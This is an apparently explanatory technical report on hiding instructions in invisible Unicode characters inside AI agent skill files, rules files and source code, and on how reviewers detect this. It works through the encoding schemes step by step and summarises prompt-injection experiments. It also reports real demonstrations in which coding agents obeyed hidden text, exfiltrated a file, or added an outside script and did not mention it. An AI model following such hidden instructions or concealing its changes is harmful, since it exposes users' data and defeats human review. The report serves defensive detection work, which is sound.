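# Invisible Unicode characters as a sign of tampering in AI agent skill files and generated code

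## Invisible characters and the files that AI agents read

Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, includes several hundred characters that are normally invisible. Some mark where a program may break a line of Thai, while others turn a plain heart symbol into a red emoji or keep Arabic and English in the right order on one line. Programs and language models still receive these characters when they read a file. This matters more now that people use plain text files to direct AI coding agents (programs in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands). An invisible character in such a file can mean that the agent received something no human reviewer saw, or just that somebody typed an emoji.

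### What a text file holds

Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal (base-16) digits. Capital A, for example, is U+0041. The shape on the screen, called a glyph, comes from a font. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that explains its design, Unicode deals only with the codes, while fonts and display software determine the shapes. Several characters may share one glyph. Plain text is a sequence of codes, and two programs may display the same sequence differently.

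Files store code points as bytes. UTF-8, the most common encoding, uses one byte for each basic English letter, digit or punctuation mark and two to four bytes for everything else. For example, UTF-8 stores the word "cat" as the three bytes 63 61 74 (in hexadecimal). Inserting U+200B, the zero width space, after the "c" changes the bytes to 63 E2 80 8B 61 74. The word now has six bytes and four code points, but most screens still show three letters. A program that compares the two versions byte by byte will detect the change, which a person comparing them by eye on those screens would miss.

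Many of these characters are invisible by design. Unicode classes them as "default ignorable", which means that software that doesn't support one should draw nothing instead of a placeholder such as an empty box. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the chapter that defines most of them, also allows a "Show Hidden" mode that gives them a visible mark. So whether a reviewer sees anything depends on the editor and its settings.

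Four families matter most for tampering:

| Family | Code points | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B, U+200C, U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | U+200B allows a line break in scripts without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. U+200C and U+200D loosen or tighten the connection between neighbouring letters, and U+200D also joins several emoji into one. U+2060 forbids a line break. U+FEFF, at the start of a file, marks its encoding. |
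| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Originally labels for the language of a text; today parts of certain emoji, such as some regional flags. |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Each selects a form of the character before it, for example the emoji version of a symbol or a particular form of a Chinese character. |
| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | They set the display order where right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew meet left-to-right text. |

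Unicode deprecated tag characters in version 5.1 because language tagging, their original purpose, had turned out to be complicated and unnecessary. It then revived all but one of them in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for emoji. Most of them copy the ASCII characters, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, one for one. For example, U+E0041 corresponds to U+0041, the letter A. The designers wanted software to be able to separate tags from ordinary text easily, and as a side effect they created a complete invisible alphabet.

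Unicode has 256 variation selectors. A selector changes how a character is displayed only if the Unicode Consortium officially lists the combination of the two. Otherwise it has no visible effect, but its bytes remain in the file.

The table leaves out some rarer characters, such as U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, which affects sorting and the order of accents. It also leaves out unusual spaces and look-alike letters, which people often confuse with invisible characters. Unusual spaces take up room on the screen. U+00A0, the no-break space, is exactly as wide as an ordinary space but prevents a line break, and U+202F is a narrower version used in French before some punctuation marks. A reader has no reason to suspect the gap, but a Python program with U+00A0 in its indentation will not run. Look-alike letters are fully visible. The Latin "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) look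 the same in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as distinct characters because they belong to different scripts. A look-alike can disguise one name as another, but it can't add hidden text to a line.

### Skills and other instruction files

An instruction file is a text file that an AI agent reads as standing directions. The most elaborate kind is part of a skill, a folder that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

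The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires it to open with a short block of metadata containing a name and a description. The instructions follow as a body of formatted text, and the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A name may contain only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, so an invisible character there violates the format. The rules limit the description to 1,024 characters and ask for useful keywords, but they place no format restrictions on the body.

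An agent does not read the whole folder at once. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) walks through the sequence with a skill for PDF documents:

1. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message.
2. The user asks for something that involves a PDF. The model judges from the description that the skill is relevant, and the agent reads the full SKILL.md.
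3. SKILL.md mentions a second file with directions for filling in forms. The agent opens that file only if the task calls for it.

A hidden instruction in a description therefore reaches the model in every session, even those unrelated to the skill, while one in the body reaches it only when the skill is used. The agent can run a script without reading it, in which case, as Li and colleagues point out, the model receives only the output. Any invisible characters in the script then reach the Python or JavaScript interpreter but not the model. This makes hidden text in a skill's prose a different problem from hidden text in its code, even when the code points are identical.

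CLAUDE.md, a simpler instruction file, holds directions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads the file at the start of every session, along with any CLAUDE.md files in the folders above, and joins their contents. CLAUDE.md can also import other files by name, up to four steps deep, so the model may receive text from files that a reviewer of CLAUDE.md never opened. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments (notes between special markers) before the text reaches the model, so a person who opens the raw file sees text that the model doesn't receive.

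Many agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format, and Claude Code reads it when a project has no CLAUDE.md. GitHub Copilot has copilot-instructions.md, and Cursor has .cursorrules. Among projects that coding agents had worked on, *Agent READMEs* (2025) found 1,925 repositories with such files, containing 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 copilot-instructions.md files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) took a census of 22,854 active public projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark or a like). *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that 26.3% of the projects in that census had agent instructions.

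### Documentation that an agent acts on

The AGENTS.md project page describes the format as a README for agents, after the file that traditionally introduces a software project to people. Much of a typical AGENTS.md reads like documentation, with setup steps, code style and testing instructions. But according to the same page, an agent will try to run the test commands in the file and fix any failures before it finishes, so text that would only inform a human reader can cause commands to run on the user's machine.

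It is less certain how strongly such a sentence influences the model. According to the Claude Code documentation, CLAUDE.md is context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee, and its text arrives as a message after the system prompt. Li and colleagues think an activated skill has more authority, equal to that of the system prompt, and that nothing marks its text as untrusted, though they add that models differ in how they resolve a conflict between a skill and the user. No technical barrier separates instructions from background information in either case. A well-built database query has such a barrier because it sends the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the database cannot mistake data for a command. But a skill's instructions and background information share one channel, and the model reads all of it as language.

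This makes prompt injection possible, which means placing instructions in material a model reads so that it follows them against the user's wishes. The familiar cases involve emails and web pages, where a defender can look for commands in text that should contain none. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) argue in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that this defence fails for skills, because a skill by definition consists of instructions. They added one plausible line to a PowerPoint skill, telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code ran it without asking for approval, because the user had earlier chosen "don't ask again" for similar commands.

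That line was visible, so an attacker does not need invisible characters, and a file without them can still be malicious. When they are present, though, they can be evidence of tampering. In a file made entirely of instructions, a malicious line may be worded much like the lines around it, and concealment is one of the few features that might distinguish it.

### How the files travel

Most instruction files are stored in repositories. A repository is a project's folder together with its recorded history. Each recorded version is a commit, which has an author, a committer, two dates and a message. Anyone who clones (downloads) a repository also gets its instruction files, which is why Anthropic's documentation on skills advises people to review a project's skills before they trust the repository. People can also fork a repository, which creates a copy under another account, or open a pull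 request to ask the project's maintainers to accept a set of changes.

A program's supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services behind it. A supply chain attack tampers with one of these and relies on ordinary distribution to spread the result to victims. Conventional code libraries are usually distributed through registries that record versions, while skills mostly spread by copying. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories and found that 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the set. Such copies keep every invisible character. If two files look identical but differ by one invisible character, this method counts them as different skills, a limitation that an investigator can use.

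In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the recorded history of such files to reconstruct who copied from whom. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories through twelve generations of copies. Only 20.9% of copies pick up a later edit to their source, whereas projects that copy ordinary code files pick up security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. If a maintainer removes a hidden character from the original, most copies will probably keep it, and the person who finds it in one of them may be many copies removed from whoever inserted it.

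Marketplaces add another route. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted more than two million listings on SkillsMP alone, and *SkillTrace* (2026) describes paid markets such as Agensi and free directories such as ClawHub. According to Li and colleagues, the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. They also note that users approve a skill rather than a particular version of its text, so their approval carries over to any edit made after installation. In Claude Code, an edited SKILL.md takes effect within the running session.

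*Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test in which the author used tag characters to hide instructions in a copy of a genuine OpenAI skill, and Claude Code followed them. The author also scanned OpenAI's skill collection and a public skill marketplace. The scan found invisible characters, but none formed a sequence of instructions. The hits were typical emoji and a few test cases written for security scanners.

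A reviewer who finds an invisible character in a SKILL.md or a source file does not yet know how it got there. What can the reviewer conclude from it about tampering, and what should they check next to explain it?

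## How text is hidden in invisible characters, and how legitimate use differs

A reviewer can learn a lot from a file before looking at its history. A long run of invisible characters can hold a message or a whole program. A single one can hold at most a letter, but it can also break a command, join two emoji or complete a Persian word. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs to know how the hiding schemes work and where such characters legitimately appear in Unicode text.

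### Three ways to hide the word "Hi"

The letters in "Hi" have the code points 72 and 105, or 48 and 69 in hexadecimal. To hide the word, a person needs only a rule that turns those numbers into invisible characters, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it.

To hide text as tag characters, a writer adds hexadecimal E0000 to each character's code point. "H" (U+0048) becomes U+E0048, and "i" (U+0069) becomes U+E0069. Subtracting E0000 from each recovers "Hi". This method covers only printable ASCII characters. A hidden line break would need U+E000A, which Unicode has left unassigned.

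Zero-width binary writes each character's code in binary, using two invisible characters as the digits. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which tests whether language models follow hidden instructions, uses U+200B for 0 and U+200C for 1. H is 01001000 in binary, so it becomes U+200B, U+200C, U+200B, U+200B, U+200C, U+200B, U+200B, U+200B. The letter i (01101001) takes another eight, so "Hi" takes sixteen invisible characters.

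The third scheme uses variation selectors. There happen to be 256 of them, and a byte can have 256 values, so each selector can stand for one byte value. Bytes 0 to 15 become U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and bytes 16 to 255 become U+E0100 to U+E01EF. For the H, 72 minus 16 is 56, or hexadecimal 38, so it becomes U+E0138. For the i, 105 minus 16 is 89, or hexadecimal 59, so it becomes U+E0159. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* works through the same arithmetic for malware discovered in October 2025.

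| Form of "Hi" | Code points | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | U+0048 U+0069 | 2 | 2 |
| Tag characters | U+E0048 U+E0069 | 2 | 8 |
| Variation selectors | U+E0138 U+E0159 | 2 | 8 |
| Zero-width binary | sixteen, each U+200B or U+200C | 16 | 48 |

A 1,000-character English instruction would therefore add about 4,000 bytes to a file if encoded as tags or selectors, and about 24,000 if encoded as zero-width binary. The malware that Endor Labs examined had a run of 6,492 selectors, or roughly 26 kilobytes of text that looks empty. A file far larger than its visible contents is worth opening in a hex viewer, which displays the raw bytes.

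Tags can copy only ASCII, while the other two schemes can carry any bytes, including Chinese text or a compressed program. Other invisible characters could also be used. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and tested them in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect, which is enough for a private alphabet with one symbol for each of ASCII's 128 values. The 235 don't include the variation selectors, which Unicode classes as combining marks. The paper also cautions that a character invisible in one program may be visible in another.

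Hidden text may need a separate decoder to take effect, depending on what is meant to read it. A language model might read tag characters directly, because each one stands for a single ordinary character and they keep the original order. Zero-width binary is harder, since the model has to group the digits in eights and convert each group. But Graves found that GPT-5.2 decoded zero-width binary far more often than tags, while Claude Opus 4 did the reverse. A model that can't read either form unaided may still be able to decode it with a few lines of Python, if it notices the characters and can run code. The same would presumably work for variation selectors, which Graves did not test.

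Python and JavaScript interpreters don't decode these characters on their own. They treat a run of variation selectors between quotation marks as ordinary string data. To run, hidden code therefore needs a decoder function that converts the characters back into bytes and a command that executes the result. Both are visible, so a reviewer can search for them. An instruction file may have no decoder, but it may contain a visible hint, such as instructions to the model for interpreting certain code points.

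### Bidirectional controls

Bidirectional controls reorder visible text rather than encode a hidden message, so a person and a program can read the same line differently. For example, U+202E forces text to run from right to left, and U+202C ends the effect. If the letters a, b and c appear between them in a file, the screen shows "cba", but the file still stores the letters in their original order. Other controls let an author move a stretch of text as a single block, and nesting them lets the author move whole words almost anywhere in the line.

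In *Trojan Source*, made public in November 2021, Boucher and Anderson used this to write programs that look harmless on screen. Most compilers reject stray control characters in the working parts of a program but accept them in comments and quoted strings. JavaScript's standard, as reproduced in read262's *Unicode Format-Control Characters*, permits every format character there because they help people edit and display text. Display software ignores where a comment ends, so controls placed inside one can make its text appear outside it, or make working code appear to be part of it.

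One of their Python examples appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. The word "return" looks like part of the function's description, but in the file it comes just after the description, so the function stops before subtracting anything and the balance stays at 100. In a C example, a check for administrator rights looks like working code but is inside a comment. In JavaScript, they extended a quoted string to include what looked like a comment after it, which made a comparison fail when it should have succeeded. They produced working examples in twelve languages. Each reordering has to fit on one line because a line break ends its effect.

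The difference between displayed and stored text also matters when a coding agent asks for permission to run a command. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a person who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one displayed. The model receives the characters in their stored order, so the deception targets the human reviewer.

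Compilers and editors changed quickly after the disclosure. Rust's developers released a new compiler version on the same day as Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021). By default, the new version rejects programs with any of nine bidirectional controls in their strings or comments. The developers also searched everything ever published on crates.io, Rust's package registry, and found the controls in five packages, none of them malicious. Many other large compilers, editors and code hosts added defences, according to Boucher and Anderson, though the language specifications had not changed when they wrote. Visual Studio Code showed the misleading version in their October 2021 tests. Since version 1.66, it has laid out each comment, string and name separately, so that reordered text can't move from one into another.

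People still disagree about whether to ban the controls from source code. A ban is Boucher and Anderson's simplest proposal, and a milder version would require authors to close every control inside the comment or string where it opens. The Unicode Consortium opposes a ban in *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), because programmers who write in Hebrew or Arabic need these characters to make their code legible. It also gives an example in which a ban would not help. A loop in Ada seems to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the file has the two letters in the opposite order, so the loop never runs. The line contains no controls, only Hebrew letters that display from right to left as they should.

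The milder rule would flag some honest code, because the Consortium recommends a conversion tool that puts an opening control before some right-to-left comments and deliberately leaves it open when the comment runs to the end of the line. The rule would also miss U+200F, the right-to-left mark, which has no closing counterpart. In one of the Consortium's Rust examples, two of these marks make a left bit shift look like a right shift. The Rust advisory's list of nine code points omits U+200F too. The better check for a suspicious line is to display it in stored order, with the controls visible, and see whether its meaning changes.

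### Where Unicode expects invisible characters

Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text in languages such as Persian. Most Persian letters connect to their neighbours, and U+200C breaks the connection where spelling requires it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a sequence of letters that means "names" without the character and "a letter" with it. The correct spelling of the Malayalam word for eyewitness also requires U+200C, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka requires U+200D.

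The same document describes where a joiner can plausibly make a difference. It allows U+200C between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, it allows either joiner after a virama, a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel, with some conditions on what follows. These rules permit some useless joiners. Tamil, for example, uses a joiner in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules permit look the same with or without it. The rules are most useful in English text, where letters don't connect and there is no virama, so a joiner between two letters has no accepted purpose.

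Emoji account for many of the rest. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's emoji standard (2019) distinguishes symbols that appear by default as plain text from those that appear as emoji. A symbol that defaults to text needs the selector U+FE0F to become an emoji. Even a common emoji may contain two invisible characters in a row. The burning heart, for example, consists of a heart (U+2764), the selector U+FE0F, the joiner U+200D and a flame (U+1F525).

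Variation selectors follow a stricter rule, which reviewers can use. According to the Unicode Consortium, a valid sequence is one visible character followed by one selector, so when two selectors appear in a row, at least one of them is invalid. The selectors from U+E0100 upward are for Chinese characters and their relatives in Japanese and Korean, so even a single one after an English letter has no official function.

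Some security papers overlook that tag characters were revived for emoji. Graves describes them as deprecated, but only U+E0001, the old language tag, still is. Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* explains that a regional flag begins with a particular emoji and ends with U+E007F. Scotland's flag is a black flag (U+1F3F4), followed by five tags that spell "gbsct" and then U+E007F. England uses "gbeng" and Wales uses "gbwls". The Consortium's code chart still strongly discourages using tags to label languages, so a language label would be unusual too, though harmless.

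UTF-8 files don't need a byte order mark (U+FEFF) at the start, but some Windows programs rely on it. If somebody joins two files without removing the second one's mark, it ends up in the middle of the result. A reviewer who finds one there should check whether a heading or a block of imported text begins at that point.

### Tests that separate the two

These rules suggest five things to check. None requires the reviewer to know who made the change.

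| Test | Ordinary use | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | U+FEFF at the start of a file; a joiner within a Persian word or an emoji | Between English words, at the end of a line, or between quotation marks that look empty |
| Neighbouring characters | A symbol before U+FE0F; a black flag before tags and U+E007F after them | English letters or spaces, or other selectors |
| Run length | One selector, a few joiners, or six tags in a flag | Eight zero-width characters for each letter; any run of selectors; a long run of tags |
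| Distinct symbols | The same U+FE0F again and again | Two zero-width characters in an irregular pattern, or a dozen or more different tags or selectors |
| Decoding | Nothing readable, or a region code such as "gbsct" | Words, commands or program code |

Legitimate runs of zero-width characters are usually much shorter than runs that hide text. The Unicode Consortium describes using three joiners in a row for the rare case where two letters should take their connecting shapes without merging into one. Eight-bit binary needs eight characters for a single letter, and 96 for the twelve-character message "Reply VIOLET" in Graves's tests. Length alone can still mislead, since a faulty program might insert U+200B a hundred times in a row. Counting the distinct characters helps, because a binary message needs two, one for each digit, and a run of repeated U+200B has only one.

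Counting the distinct variation selectors in a file also helps distinguish heavy emoji use from hidden text. A project's documentation may contain hundreds of selectors because of emoji, but nearly all of them will be U+FE0F. An English sentence hidden in selectors would use a different selector for each distinct letter it contains, plus one for the space.

Successful decoding is the strongest of these signs, but its strength depends on the scheme. Every run of tags in the ASCII range decodes to printable characters by design, so the result means little unless it forms words or commands. A long run of zero-width binary is much less likely to decode to printable characters by chance. If the digits were random, each group of eight would have a 95 in 256 chance of giving a printable ASCII character, and twelve groups in a row would all do so about 7 times in a million. Trying both assignments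 of 0 and 1 at all eight starting points, as a careful reviewer would, takes sixteen attempts and raises the chance of an accidental success to about 1 in 9,000, and most of those successes would be gibberish. Real stray characters aren't random, so the figure is only a guide, but readable English from such a run is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A failed attempt at decoding proves much less than a successful one, because whoever hid the message may have encrypted or compressed it, or used another alphabet. The message may also be scattered, with one invisible character after each visible word, so every run is one character long. To catch a scattered message, a reviewer should extract all the invisible characters from the file in order, set aside those in valid emoji or correct spelling, and decode the rest as a single sequence.

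### One character in the wrong place

The tests work best on long runs of invisible characters. Suppose instead that a SKILL.md file tells an agent to run "npm test" and that a single U+200B follows "npm". English spelling doesn't need the character, but one character cannot hold an instruction. A shell would normally look for a program whose name includes the invisible character, fail to find it and report an error. A careless copy from a web page would explain why the character is there.

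The stray U+200B may also be deliberate. Boucher and Anderson tried to define functions whose names contained an invisible character, so that a call to what looked like a standard function would run the attacker's version. Almost every compiler they tested rejected the code, but Apple's C compiler only gave a warning, and SQL and zsh scripts gave no error. The next step is therefore to search the project for a function, alias or file whose name contains the same character. If there is one, the command was probably meant to run it.

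An invisible character can also do damage through its position alone. If it appears in one of two otherwise identical strings, a comparison between them fails. After the disclosure of Trojan Source, open-source contributors suggested another trick, which puts an invisible character between the asterisk and the slash that close a comment. The compiler no longer recognises the closing mark and treats the following lines as part of the comment. In a Rust example, this comments out the entire body of a function. Checks based on run length, symbol count or decoding miss the character, and only its position reveals the problem. A code reviewer should therefore check first whether the character falls inside a quoted string that the program compares, a name, or a symbol that the language reads as one unit.

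Joiners inside names are harder to judge, because some are correct. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian function name meaning "update", which needs U+200C. Without it, the word becomes the man's name Behrooz. The same program has a variable called "Version" with a U+200C between the V and the e, where it has no effect. The Consortium attributes this to an ordinary slip, since a programmer who writes Persian has a key for that character. Names can also contain variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium's 2022 *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* notes that the default rules for names permit all 256 of them, although most have no visible effect in almost any context.

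A reviewer can judge such a name by listing every place it appears and comparing the code points. If the project defines "Version" once and one later mention has an extra joiner, the program will probably fail to compile, and the joiner is most likely a typing mistake. If the project defines both spellings and both work, a reader cannot tell which one a given line uses, and a typing mistake no longer explains the second definition.

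## Tests of whether AI agents act on hidden text

A hidden instruction has no effect if the model doesn't receive the characters, can't decode them or doesn't follow the instruction. Some researchers have measured how often models comply over many trials in controlled experiments. Others have attacked a real coding agent and reported what it did.

### An experiment with trivia questions

Reverse CAPTCHA, the benchmark by Graves that uses two of the encodings described above, is the most tightly controlled of these tests. Each of its 30 trivia questions has a known answer and contains a hidden instruction to reply with a different word. If a model gives that word instead of the right answer, it has almost certainly read the hidden text.

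Each question comes in nine versions. One is a control with no hidden text. The other eight combine two encodings, tag characters and zero-width binary, with four levels of help:

1. The model gets no hint.
2. The system prompt names the code points and says that they encode an instruction.
3. The system prompt gives the complete decoding rules.
4. The system prompt gives the complete rules, and the hidden text begins with an order to ignore all previous instructions.

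That makes 270 cases. Graves ran them on three models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. A reply counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. These are the rates across all the versions with hidden text:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
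| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

When a model with the Python tool complied, its reply typically contained code that decoded the characters. A ranking elsewhere in the paper lists lower figures labeled "tools ON", such as 47.4% for Sonnet 4, but these figures appear to combine the runs with and without tools.

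Six of the eight versions behind the 71.2% figure for Sonnet 4 included a hint, so the figure is not the chance that the model obeys hidden text in a file it happens to open. With neither hints nor tools, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With tools but no hints, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. The highest rates, 98% to 100%, occurred only with both, in the most susceptible pairings of model and encoding. Graves therefore uses the results with hints to measure what the models can decode, and the results without hints to measure what they do spontaneously.

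Whether an attacker can supply a hint depends on the file. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't control the system prompt of the agent that reads it. A skill's author has some control over that prompt through the skill's description, and can also put decoding rules in the skill's body. But a hint is most useful in readable text, where a reviewer can find it. Instructions for converting code points into letters have no obvious purpose in a spreadsheet skill, for example.

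Graves also tested whether an order to ignore previous instructions made models more likely to follow the hidden text. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4. Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have triggered stronger instruction-following in Sonnet. A simpler explanation might be that Sonnet had more help, because the forceful wording always came with the complete decoding rules, while the figures for the plain wording appear to include the cases with no hint. Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less despite the extra help, so they probably do resist this kind of language.

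The hidden instructions called only for a wrong answer to a trivia question. A model that replies "VIOLET" on request might still refuse to upload a password file. The experiment therefore tests whether hidden text can steer a model at all, but doesn't measure how often a harmful request would succeed.

### How the characters reach a model

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are numbered pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token. Tag characters are too rare to have their own tokens, so many tokenizers represent them by their bytes. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) shows that DeepSeek's tokenizer turns each tag character into three or four tokens.

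In UTF-8, every tag character starts with the same two bytes, and the last two identify the letter. In a hidden "Hi", for example, the H is F3 A0 81 88 and the i is F3 A0 81 A9. Yeung proposes that a model trained on enough text can interpret the whole message from the last two bytes of each character. This would explain why some models read tags without any decoding rules, though Yeung doesn't test it against alternatives.

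Some models readily decode such text and others do not, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that probes models for weaknesses. In some cases, the provider deletes the characters before they reach the model. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that OpenAI seems to be the only major vendor that removes tag characters at the model or API level. The same post describes how Sourcegraph fixed the problem in Amp, its coding agent, and advises other developers to remove tag characters before a model processes any input.

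In Graves's experiment, with tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width binary and almost none of those in tags. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tags, but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width binary. Graves attributes the difference to tokenizers or training data, but OpenAI's filter may explain GPT-5.2's low score on tags. Graves used OpenAI's API, and if it deleted the tags, GPT-5.2 never received those instructions, so the score would not measure its ability or willingness to follow them. Not all of Anthropic's models did better with tags. Haiku 4.5 followed instructions in zero-width binary slightly more often, at 27.5% against 22.5% when runs with and without tools are combined.

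A filter on the model's input might not fully protect a coding agent. Graves put the hidden text in the prompt, but a coding agent usually works with files on a disk. If something prompts the agent to write a script that decodes a file's invisible characters, the script reads them directly and returns ordinary letters, which a filter for tag characters would not remove.

### Tests on later models

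The most recent tests come from education. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that lets teachers use tag characters to hide an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot also receives the hidden instruction, which is to begin its response with a reminder about honest work and end with a fixed code word. A teacher who finds the code word in an essay has reason to talk to the student.

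A hidden instruction must survive copying before it can work. The hidden text remained intact in plain text, Markdown, e-mail, Word, Google Docs, PDF, Slack, Discord, and other formats and services. X removed it from posts, and some versions of Apple Notes occasionally removed it too.

Aiersilan and colleagues gave each model four assignments three times, without decoding hints, and finished these trials by the end of July 2026. Their ratings also draw on announcements by vendors and reports by other security researchers:

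| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Followed the hidden text every time | Claude 3, 3.5 and 4; GPT-4, 4o and 4 Turbo; Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro; Grok 4 Fast; Qwen3 (235B) |
| Followed it in fewer than half the trials | DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Codestral |
| Received it but never followed it | Qwen2.5 (72B) |
| Never followed it, apparently because the characters did not reach the model | GPT-5 series; Mistral Large and Medium; Llama 3; Llama 4 Scout |

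Twelve trials are enough to show a large difference between models but not to estimate a model's compliance rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that complies in all twelve trials could have a true rate as low as about 74%, and one that never complies could have a true rate as high as about 26%.

The Claude 4 models are in the top row, yet they hardly ever complied without hints in Graves's experiment. Differences between the tasks may account for this. Graves's hidden text contradicted the visible question, and a reply that gave both answers didn't count as compliance. The teachers' hidden text asks for something a model can add while still doing the assignment, and the code word counted wherever it appeared. The teachers' text is also longer and by default goes at the end of the assignment, while Graves put the zero-width text between the first two words of the question.

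A malicious skill would probably resemble the assignments more than the trivia questions, because an attacker usually wants the agent to finish the visible task and do something else unnoticed. That makes Graves's near-zero rate less reassuring. However, the pasted assignment is part of the user's own message, and a model may give less weight to an instruction in a file it opens during a task.

In August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden text in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to it, which fits the theory that OpenAI removes the characters. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text but did not follow it. It warned the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters, and summarised them.

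They also tested what a student could type to stop the hidden text from working. Telling the model to ignore any instructions in the pasted material nearly always worked. Forbidding introductions, reminders and closing lines was less reliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed that visible instruction every time, but the two larger models usually followed the hidden text instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five.

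Asking the model to restate the assignment and pasting the restatement into a new session blocked the hidden text in all 18 trials. None of the restatements contained tag characters. An agent could make a suspicious skill safer in the same way by rewriting it in its own words, but an investigator would need the original file to see the hidden text.

An agent can treat a pasted essay question as material and ignore any orders in it. This defence works very well on assignments but is hard to apply to skills, because an agent cannot use a skill if it ignores all the skill's instructions. It would have to decide which instructions belong in the skill.

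Tests of consumer chatbots disagree in places. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to hidden text in tests by the security company FireTail, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude were not. Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude as fully compliant with hidden instructions. Both results could be right if the tests used different versions of Claude, or if a filter in the chat product removed characters that the underlying model would have followed. Results also depend on where the text is hidden. In FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), a test that hid instructions behind an emoji, the attack worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok. It failed on DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's assistant.

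### Demonstrations on coding agents

A coding agent that obeys hidden text can change a program or run a command, whereas a chatbot may just write an odd sentence. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes an attack that the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The researchers made a rules file, which the code editor Cursor reads for instructions. The file contained harmless visible guidance on writing HTML and a hidden instruction. They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page loaded a script from an outside site that stood in for an attacker's, and the agent's reply did not mention the script.

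Besides the request for the script, the hidden text contained a story that presented the script as a security requirement and an instruction not to mention the change. Karliner says the technique uses zero-width joiners, bidirectional markers and other invisible characters. However, tag characters probably carried the message, because bidirectional controls only reorder visible text and the post's references are about tag characters.

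Pillar showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot. That version used Copilot's own instruction file, copilot-instructions.md (Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, 2025).

Cursor and GitHub both said users were responsible. Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for managing the risk. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, but Cursor did not change its position. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

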